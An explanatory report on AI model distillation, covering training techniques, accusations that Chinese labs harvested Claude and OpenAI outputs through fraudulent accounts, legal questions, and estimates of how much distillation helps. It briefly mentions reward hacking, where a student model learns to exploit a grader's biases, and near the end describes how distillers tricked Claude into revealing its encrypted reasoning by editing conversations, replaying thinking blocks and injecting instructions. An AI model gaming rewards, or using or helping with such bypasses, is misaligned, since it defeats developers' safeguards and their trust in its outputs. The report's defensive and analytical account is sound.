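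The *DeepSeek-R1* paper describes how DeepSeek used its own V3 model as a judge when it trained R1. DeepSeek asked V3 four times which of two candidate answers to a question was better, shuffling their order so that position would not affect the result. It kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and trained a separate reward model to predict V3's judgements. A follower could run the same procedure with a leader's model as the judge. Hiding the leader's reasoning traces would do little to prevent this, because the follower needs only the verdicts. Verdicts are also short, so they cost little to buy.

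The weakness of training on a grader's verdicts is that the student learns whatever earns the reward. If the grader gives higher scores to long answers or confident openings, the student will produce more of them. DeepSeek noticed this effect, called reward hacking, and used its preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. A verdict also contains much less information than a worked solution. It is most useful for tasks where neither a program nor a single reference answer can determine whether a response is good.

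### On-policy distillation

A student model trained only on its teacher's text will eventually write something the teacher would not have, and its training has not covered how to continue from there. If the chance of such a slip is 0.1% at each step, a 1,000-step solution has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Researchers call training on the teacher's text off-policy because the student did not write that text.

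On-policy distillation has the student write the attempt. The teacher then reads it and gives its own probabilities for each word at each point, and the student moves towards them. At each point the penalty is usually

Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where q is again the student and p the teacher. In the milk example this comes to about 0.3 for student A and 1.5 for student B. Almost all of B's penalty comes from "laptop", to which it gives 35% and the teacher 0.2%. This formula falls hardest on words that the student would write and the teacher would not, so it suits correcting mistakes.

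The student gets far more feedback from a teacher's corrections than from reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a right-or-wrong reward provides about one bit of information for the entire attempt, however long, while the teacher's corrections provide some for every word.

Alibaba's Qwen team compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), using each to continue training the same student model, which had 8 billion parameters and had already trained off-policy.

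| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | GPQA | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 55.6% | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better on every test and took a tenth of the computing time, 1,800 hours. That figure excludes the time needed to train the teacher model, so the method saves time only for someone who already has the teacher.

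The Qwen team also claimed that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. Its evidence is that the share of AIME problems the student solved at least once in 64 tries rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 exam and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 exam. Each exam has 30 questions, so the student solved only one more problem on each, which is too little to support the claim.

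Generating the student's attempts takes a lot of computation. *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) found that the corrections are most informative near the beginning of an attempt. Stopping each attempt early cut the computation by a factor of 2 to 40 and matched the full method's results on long reasoning.

The usual way of doing this requires the teacher to report probabilities for the student's words, which an outsider can't get from a closed model. In 2025, Microsoft Research developed a method that needs only the teacher's text. It trained another model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the student when the two were hard to tell apart.

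Many followers now use on-policy distillation with their own models as teachers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train a separate version of its V4 model for each field, then trains one student on corrections from all of them. The teachers are the same size as the student and come from the same base model. Z.ai uses an earlier version of GLM-5 as the teacher to recover skills the model lost during later training. A follower that reports using distillation may therefore not have used a leader's model.

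### Where distillation falls short

In DeepSeek's experiment, the smallest student, with about a twentieth of the parameters of the largest, scored 44 points lower on AIME but only 10 lower on MATH. Small students keep routine skills but lose the ones that need long, careful work. Better traces don't necessarily solve this, and the strongest available model is not always the best one to copy. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that small students improve more from short, simple reasoning than from a strong model's long traces, and most of all from a mixture. *Small for Small* reports a similar result for image models. When training data was scarce, smaller or half-trained teachers often produced better students than large ones did.

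A habit such as checking one's work appears in nearly every trace, so a student sees it thousands of times, while a particular fact about an enzyme may appear once or never. The 1.5B student scored 33.8% on GPQA, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* cites a 2025 study in which an R1-distilled model scored 14.7% lower on medical tasks than the base model it came from. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, measured broad gains on MMLU-Pro, but their student was large and the test's questions mostly reward reasoning with knowledge the model already has. A follower that wants a leader's factual knowledge has to ask about each subject separately or get the knowledge from pre-training.

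**Unfamiliar tasks.** The same article relies heavily on a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained models on tasks such as a card game and then changed the rules. Models trained by reinforcement learning improved by 3.5 to 11% on the changed tasks, while those fine-tuned on example solutions got worse, by up to 79.5%. The article goes too far in concluding from this that distilled models can't generalise. Chu and colleagues used examples with a fixed method of solution, whereas in R1's traces the model changes its method as it goes, and training on mathematics alone improved Hu's student model in science. Still, their result is a good reason to distrust a distilled model's score on any test that resembles its training data.

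Lambert writes that researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's outputs, for reasons that are hard to predict. Data can be correct without being useful. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) gave the same student data from three teachers and got different results. Lambert calls making good use of a leader's outputs "fundamentally a research problem", which means a follower needs skilled researchers even to copy.

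Leaders usually show only a summary of a model's reasoning and its final reply. Followers therefore can't train on the full reasoning traces, which helped most in the experiments with R1, though what remains has some value. *When Internalization Fails* (2026) tested several replacements for full traces to find cheaper, shorter training examples. The best was the text that the teacher writes after it finishes reasoning, which customers can see. It worked better than summaries of equal length.

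**Long tasks.** An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as repairing a program by running it, reading the errors and trying again. A recording of a leader's agent shows only the steps it took. Once the student makes a different choice, the program responds differently, and the recording no longer shows what to do next. The student therefore needs reinforcement learning, in which it makes its own attempts and learns from the results. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the computing used in reinforcement learning, and that another model's text can't replace them. Recordings are still a good start. Moonshot built simulated tools and users to produce such examples for Kimi K2, and a follower that collects them from a leader can skip that work.

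### When a student can pass its teacher

A student model that only copied its teacher could at best match it, with some errors added. Students sometimes surpass their teachers because developers rarely rely on copying alone.

A student that trains only on its teacher's correct solutions can learn to succeed more often than the teacher does on a first try. Suppose the teacher solves a certain kind of problem in 40% of attempts. If a developer collects eight attempts at a problem, there is a 98% chance that at least one is correct. This method works where someone can check the answers easily, as in mathematics and programming. Even without selection, a student the same size as its teacher can do as well or slightly better, as *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes. The teacher's probabilities contain more information about each example than the right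 answer alone.

A lab can also continue training the student with reinforcement learning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that the Chinese company Skywork did this with DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, which then scored 79.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. Smaller students gained more from the same training: one 7B model rose from 55.5% to 69.8% and a 1.5B model from 28.9% to 43.1%. Mathematics is the easiest subject for this because the answers can be checked, and matching R1 on one exam doesn't mean matching it overall. But the results show that the teacher's score doesn't limit the student's. Hu and colleagues expect distilled models to be better starting points for reinforcement learning than base models, because they try a wider variety of approaches and so give the training more successes to reinforce.

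A student can also learn from several teachers. When DeepSeek merges its specialists, the student can be the better model overall without beating the mathematics teacher at mathematics. An outsider could do something similar by taking programming examples from one leader and mathematics examples from another. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, uses the same model as teacher and student. It gives one copy a hint about how to behave, then trains another copy to match it without seeing the hint.

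Lambert uses these possibilities to argue against the claim that Chinese models can never pass American ones by distilling. For a time, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was better than its larger Opus, and he attributes much of that to distillation from Opus inside the company. He says a follower is "unlikely" to do the same and that it depends a lot on release dates. Zhang Yiming gave a similar reason for giving up distillation at ByteDance. Anthropic could pick any version of Opus as the teacher, including unfinished ones, and read its probabilities. A follower has to wait for a release, collect what text it can and then train its own model. By the time that model passes its teacher, the leader may have a better one.

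## Which developers have trained on leaders' outputs

In January 2025, within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. It repeated the accusation in a memo to Congress on 12 February 2026. Google published a report that month describing one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. Google said such attempts came from companies and researchers around the world, but it did not name any of them.

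In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of holding more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic said it caught MiniMax before the lab had released the model it was training. It also said that when it launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

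### Anthropic's September figures

The largest numbers come from Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which accuses seven Chinese labs. Anthropic counted exchanges for five of them, over quite different periods.

| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
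| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The last column is each total divided by the length of its period. Actual daily traffic varied, and Alibaba's peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges. DeepSeek's total is well below Moonshot's, but DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests a day as Moonshot in the two weeks Anthropic measured. The five totals add up to nearly 190 million, more than ten times the February figure.

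Anthropic gave no new count for the other two labs, SenseTime and MiniMax. It says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also says MiniMax secretly owns a company that resells access to American models, and infers that MiniMax wanted the customers' conversations for training. It infers this partly because the reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own.

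### What the labs used the exchanges for

Much of the traffic went into training data. According to Anthropic, Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning and fine-tuned its Qwen models on it, including versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai also tried to collect the reasoning, which Anthropic does not show to customers in full, and found ways around the safeguards protecting it.

Several labs used Claude as a grader. According to the February disclosure, DeepSeek asked it to score answers against a checklist so the scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Z.ai had Claude judge its models' answers and filter its training data, and Xiaomi used it to judge answers. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai wrote hacking puzzles from public lists of software flaws and collected solutions from another American company's best model. It then used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those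 solutions.

Developers have also used Claude to build tasks for training other models. Alibaba used it to develop reinforcement-learning environments, and Z.ai had it write tasks with solutions and tests. Xiaomi sent it users' conversations with Xiaomi's own models and had it reconstruct the programming environments where those conversations took place.

In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude for politically acceptable ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer away from censored subjects.

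Some labs have used Claude for research and programming, which isn't distillation in the usual sense. Alibaba used it in its research on model architecture, and SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. Labs that use Claude this way benefit as any customer does from a good programming assistant, and they would lose that help if they lost access, even if they had never trained on Claude's text.

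Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and returned Claude's replies as if their own models had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. That is about 30,000 a day, or an eighth of its average traffic over the summer. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these replies for training, so Moonshot's total may include some that it used only to serve customers.

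Z.ai's total also overstates how much new material it gathered. Over ten days in June it sent over 3 million requests, mostly to have Claude tidy up reasoning that Z.ai had already collected. Still, these numbers are large compared with what distillation needs, since DeepSeek used about 800,000 worked solutions to train the smaller models it distilled from R1.

### How far to trust the counts

Anthropic is not neutral, since it competes with these labs and supports export controls on chips. In February it argued that distillation strengthened the case for those controls. Nobody outside the company has checked its counts, and it has not published the records behind them.

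Anthropic says it identified the labs by comparing network addresses, account details and the timing of requests. Details of some accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and it traced others to particular researchers at DeepSeek. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. Inventing claims this specific about named companies would be rash, so the labs probably did send Claude a great deal of traffic.

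Anthropic has weaker evidence of what happened to the replies, because it can normally see requests but not a competitor's training runs. SenseTime may be an exception, since its engineers used Claude to write the distillation software.

The counts also depend on what Anthropic detected. In July the legal scholar Bahrad Sokhansanj pointed out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that DeepSeek had the smallest count in February but some of China's most powerful models, and suggested that it might have distilled little more than American companies do from each other. Two months later Anthropic reported about 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek in a single fortnight. DeepSeek may have sent far more requests by then, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising them, so a low count is poor evidence that a lab abstained.

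OpenAI's latest accusation partly supports Anthropic's. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Those dates overlap with the period of Anthropic's count for the same lab. But OpenAI published no evidence for the attribution and said it was withholding details for security reasons (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). It also did not disclose how many requests had succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*).

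### Evidence from other sources

The Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents is more independent because it relies largely on what Chinese researchers and companies wrote. Three of the papers described in The Straits Times show the range.

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting set of 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
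- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026, the same university and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described having GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems. They used the plans to train a smaller model to do the same.

These papers show that Chinese researchers trained on American outputs, and that at least one leading developer did so openly, but not that Alibaba's flagship models depend on that training. The university's project used only thousands of examples, and Alibaba's paper was about small models. Companies also have good reason not to publish their most useful sources of data. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other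 people's breakthroughs.

Another approach is to look for traces of the teacher model in the student. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, describes a study led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The researchers pressed models to drop their trained self-descriptions, then scored how strongly each one showed signs of a foreign origin. Responses from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Anthropic's Claude, and responses from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. Both models scored at or near the top, along with Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus.

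A model can learn to misidentify itself by accident. People have posted huge numbers of chatbot replies online since ChatGPT's launch, and a lab that trains on web text will include some of them. A mistaken identity therefore shows that another model's text got into the training data, but not whether the lab put it there on purpose or how much it helped. All three models also date from 2024 or early 2025, well before the campaigns that Anthropic counted.

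Watermarks would be better evidence. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's text, and it can carry over into another model trained on that text. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. The test results would be much more persuasive than his statement because outsiders could check them.

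A delay at Z.ai may be further evidence. Reuters reported on 26 November that the company had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). This is weak evidence by itself, since the source is anonymous and Z.ai did not immediately comment.

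### What the two governments say

The White House made its first formal accusation on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology adviser, wrote to federal agencies that mostly China-based actors were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

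The dispute intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make K3. Moonshot denied this and credited changes to the model's architecture. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning that named six companies, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies claimed that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy, and that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. They thought Chinese leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not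 direct it.

Some of these details are hard to reconcile with other evidence. CyberScoop's summary includes Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and another model. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, six months after R1, so it could not have been used to train the original R1. Anthropic's September report says Moonshot sent requests mainly to Anthropic's Opus models and does not mention Moonshot using Fable. Fable 5 had been out for only about five weeks when Moonshot released K3, which would leave time for some final fine-tuning but not much more. The agencies may have evidence they have not published. They may also have taken much of their information from the American labs, in which case their warning does not independently confirm the labs' claims.

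China's Commerce Ministry replied to the July accusations in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models came out too soon after American ones, and were too good in some areas, for distillation to explain them.

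The timing argument is a weak general defence. A follower can start collecting a new model's outputs on launch day, and MiniMax seems to have done almost that. It can also train on the previous American model's outputs while the next model is in development. The claim that there is no evidence is also wrong, because Alibaba's own researchers published some.

Chinese officials were less categorical in private. US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting when it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. Chinese developers have since asked China's industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs.

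Donald Trump and Xi Jinping did not settle the issue when they met at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly meeting that left the disagreements over technology unresolved. In early December, American companies were still accusing Chinese ones, and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) repeated Moonshot's earlier denial.

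### Americans do it too

Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". He gave no figures and is a competitor describing his own industry, but he had little to gain by admitting that xAI did this.

American academics have openly trained models on leaders' outputs for years. In March 2023 Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning a small Llama model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. In early 2025 another team based largely at Stanford trained a reasoning model on 1,000 questions, initially paired with reasoning from Google's Gemini. Kratsios himself has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models. The Commerce Ministry's claim about American companies is plausible too, since DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows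 anyone to distill it.

The Chinese campaigns differ in scale and in how the labs got access. Alpaca's whole training set was less than half of one per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek over two weeks, and the Stanford researchers did not need thousands of false accounts. But if American followers also train on leaders' outputs, an account of dependence has to include them. Nobody has published comparable counts for American companies, and American officials have concentrated on Chinese ones, so distillation looks more exclusively Chinese than it is.

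### Terms of service and the law

OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic forbids training a competing system on Claude's output without permission. It also does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese lab that distills Claude breaks both Anthropic's access rules and its usage rules. In the United States, Stanford's team restricted Alpaca to non-commercial research partly because of OpenAI's terms.

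Breaking a contract isn't necessarily theft, and Sokhansanj argues that intellectual-property law is a poor fit for distillation. American copyright requires a human author, so it generally doesn't protect text that a model wrote. A distiller also never sees the model's code and doesn't copy a patented process. Trade-secret law protects only information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and any customer can read a model's ordinary answers.

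Events have weakened the last point. Sokhansanj accepted that the position would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. In September Anthropic claimed that several Chinese labs had obtained it. OpenAI confirmed that outside researchers had found ways to recover hidden reasoning, and has since worked to block them. A trade-secret claim now looks more promising than it did in the summer, but no court has ruled on one. Sokhansanj mentions a recent lawsuit with a related claim, but the parties settled before a judge could decide.

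The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, may fit some cases better. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that people do not break it merely by using their legitimate access for an improper purpose, so violating terms of service is generally not enough. Sokhansanj thinks a lab is more exposed if a provider cuts it off and it returns under false names. In another case, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who used others' credentials to get into a state website. On this reading, the offence would be getting past an access barrier, so a lab that distilled through an honest account would probably not commit it.

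The leaders have little protection under Chinese law. Cheung cites Han Shuo, a scholar at Xiangtan University, who reviewed the terms for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and concluded that their clauses against distillation are practically unenforceable. Han proposes that China let its developers distill foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners object.

The US government can also punish companies without going to court. Bessent said in July that covert distillation amounting to theft could lead to sanctions or a place on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to a foreign firm. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the list over distillation, according to the newsletter post *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In April a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which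 would authorise sanctions. The restrictions that took effect on 19 November apply to Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, not to distillation.

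## How much distillation speeds a follower up

Anthropic's counts measure how much text the Chinese labs collected, but not how much further behind they would be without it. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gives the most direct estimate, that their lag could almost double without distillation. The Economist's article on Chinese developers, in the Hindustan Times, reports this and puts the lag at three to six months, but does not explain how Khan reached his estimate.

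Most others who have looked at the question are more cautious. Toner (2026), who co-wrote the slipstream essay three years earlier, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that strong evidence showed Chinese firms were distilling American models, but that distillation was "far from the only factor" in their progress. In June, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called the evidence strong enough to act on but accepted that nobody could yet measure the effect precisely.

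| Source | Date | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saif Khan | October 2026 | The lag could almost double without distillation | Expert judgement |
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | Followers need several times less compute, but not ten times less | Sizes and scores of distilled models |
| Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects | February 2026 | A real help in post-training, but not crucial | Token counts, and his experience of building open models |
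| Toner | April 2026 | One factor among several | Review of the evidence |
| CNAS | June 2026 | A significant help of unknown size | Token counts and the labs' behaviour |

### Turning compute into months

Epoch AI first looked at the Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. These models seemed to need several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less than those with the same MATH score. The saving varied too much between tests to be a good measure of general ability, so Epoch AI looked for cases that held up across many tests. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Because Olmo 3's recipe included more than distillation, distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. OpenAI's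 mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons.

Using fewer tokens and parameters doesn't necessarily mean using less compute, as the essay acknowledges. The examples also differ from what the Chinese labs do, because OpenAI and DeepSeek were distilling their own models, with full access to the reasoning. Their students were also much smaller than the teachers, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, puts that at the upper end of the likely range for Claude Opus. A follower that trains a model as big as its teacher still needs enough compute to train a model of that size.

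A rough calculation puts Epoch AI's guess and Khan's on one scale. Suppose the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of r each year, and a follower has 1/n of the leader's compute. If distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of k, the follower's lag in months is

12 × log(n/k) / log(r)

The table uses a tenfold disadvantage (n = 10) and MIRI's median rate (r = 16).

| Saving from distillation (k) | Disadvantage left | Lag with distillation | Lag without | Increase |
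|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5× | 7.0 months | 10 months | 1.4 times |
| 3× | 3.3× | 5.2 months | 10 months | 1.9 times |
| 5× | 2× | 3.0 months | 10 months | 3.3 times |

A threefold saving makes the lag almost twice as long without distillation as with it, which matches Khan's estimate. This ratio is the same at any value of r, since r cancels out. If r is six, the slower rate that Ho and colleagues found, all the lags are about one and a half times as long. The match with Khan's estimate may be luck, because "several-fold" could as easily mean twofold or fivefold, and the calculation treats compute as the only reason followers lag.

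Even with an accurate figure for the lag, we could not tell how much of a follower's progress comes from distillation. In the catch-up equation, the same doubling is consistent with a follower that depends wholly on leaders and with one that makes most of its progress by itself.

### From exchanges to training data

Lambert and Epoch AI both converted Anthropic's February disclosure into tokens and got different totals. Epoch AI counted MiniMax alone, used a round figure of 10 million exchanges and assumed 10,000 tokens for each:

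10 million × 10,000 = 100 billion tokens

Lambert multiplied MiniMax and Moonshot's combined total of about 16.4 million exchanges by 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That gives 164 to 410 billion tokens, which he rounds to 150 to 400 billion. CNAS applies his range to all three labs that Anthropic named. This makes little difference, since DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would add at most 4 billion tokens.

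For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which Lambert helped build, had 20 billion tokens, and he thinks a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to 130 billion tokens at 10,000 each, but MiniMax would not have trained on all of them. Lambert says most distillation uses many tokens to clean up existing data and produces a small number of good ones. Some of the text may also be repeated, because a customer's program resends the earlier conversation with every request. The second column below assumes, for illustration, that one token in ten ends up in the training set.

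| | Every token usable | One token in ten usable |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's usable tokens | 130 billion | 13 billion |
| Relative to Olmo 3's 20-billion-token set | 650% | 65% |
| Relative to a 200-billion-token set | 65% | 6.5% |

Depending on the assumptions, Claude's output could have been most of MiniMax's fine-tuning data or a small supplement. CNAS makes the totals look larger by comparing them with DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 billion tokens. Labs have used far larger sets since R1 came out in January 2025.

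Lambert judged in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, and he was probably right. But Anthropic's September count for DeepSeek was over 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks. At the same rate of 10,000 tokens per exchange, that comes to about 121 billion tokens, nearly as much as MiniMax's February total.

### What went into Kimi K3

Several people estimated how much distillation contributed to Moonshot's Kimi K3. Lambert held to his view, writing in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He credited Moonshot with scaling up data, algorithms, architecture and training environments. He wrote this before Anthropic published its count of more than 23 million exchanges with Moonshot between May and July.

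thezvi also thinks distillation from Claude was part of the story but nowhere near all of it, and attributes much of K3's improvement to its size. The essay adds that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the Chinese trend line, so it needed no special explanation. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. If Chinese labs have been distilling for years, their trend line already includes the benefit.

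Comparing K3's training stages gives a rough idea of how much distillation helps. The essay cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pre-training was about as good as that of a model eight months older. thezvi puts K3 as a whole about six months behind the leaders and says its post-training was closer to theirs, partly because of distillation. By those figures, Moonshot's work after pre-training recovered about two months, and distillation accounts for only some of that. Both numbers are guesses, and distillation can also help with pre-training if a lab has a leader's model write or clean its training text.

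K3 was also oddly worse at hacking than at ordinary programming. One commenter quoted in the essay suggested that Claude's refusals might have stopped followers from copying its hacking skills. If so, much of K3's programming ability would have come from Claude. The same commenter had seen this weakness in all open-weight models, though, and thought it more likely that they were worse at reasoning. Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, shared a rough breakdown of K3's sources soon after its release, but mtslive reproduced it without knowing how confident he was in it.

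CNAS argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for several capable companies in a fiercely competitive market to have invested in distillation if it were not worthwhile. But distillation costs far less than building a data centre, and thezvi thinks Moonshot would do it even if it helped only a little. CNAS's better argument is that China has few companies that sell expert-written data and reinforcement-learning tasks, so its labs may depend on American models for material that American labs can buy at home.

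### ByteDance's decision

If distillation matters a lot, a lab that gives it up should fall behind its rivals. Zhang Yiming told ByteDance's staff in July that the company was giving up distillation and falling behind, according to The Economist, which relies on a paraphrase of his remarks by the Chinese technology outlet LatePost. The Economist adds that ByteDance, unlike some of its rivals, earns enough from other businesses to offer worse models while it becomes more self-sufficient.

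Other evidence is consistent with what he said. ByteDance is not among the seven labs that Anthropic accused in September, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists, or the six that American security agencies named. In late November the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index came from Moonshot, a much smaller company than ByteDance, so it is plausible that abstaining from distillation set ByteDance back.

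The comparison has several weaknesses. We don't know when ByteDance stopped distilling, or how completely. It may have distilled before July, in which case its later models would still benefit from that data. It could also train on text from Chinese open models that had learned from Claude. ByteDance serves a huge number of ordinary users through its Doubao chatbot, so it has more reason than Moonshot to prefer models that are cheap to run. Zhang Chi's account of managers chasing benchmark scores suggests another reason ByteDance might be slow.

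Zhang Yiming's explanation may be incomplete too. He gave it in the same month that the US Treasury secretary threatened sanctions over distillation, which could do a lot of harm to a company with large foreign businesses. He might also prefer to attribute the lag to a principled decision even if it had other causes.

Even without these problems, the effect would be hard to see so soon. If giving up distillation halved the catch-up rate of the middle follower in the earlier table, its gap would widen by only about 1.7 points in five months, less than the margin of error of a single model's score.

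### How leaders restricted access

Leaders first tried to stop distillation by hiding their models' reasoning. OpenAI did so with o1. Google stopped showing the full reasoning of its Gemini models in 2025, and Lambert thinks this was probably to prevent distillation. Anthropic gives customers a model's reasoning in encrypted form, as a "thinking block". The customer's program cannot read the block but sends it back with the next request so that Claude can see its earlier reasoning.

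Distillers got around the encryption by editing the conversation before the thinking block so that Claude decrypted its reasoning and printed it. Moonshot used a variant that replayed material from one session in another, according to Infobae. Alibaba instead added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the fix. Claude's servers now check that each thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to have Claude answer without the block. On several newer models, a block works only for the account that created it or a linked account, so a banned distiller cannot easily use its collected blocks from a new account. Anthropic began with accounts created on or after 31 August.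 Older accounts were exempt on models such as Claude Opus 5.5, but not on Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November.

Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to scan requests for signs of extraction, and limits or bans repeat offenders, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Since 24 September it has charged for some requests it blocks. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that it has banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began.

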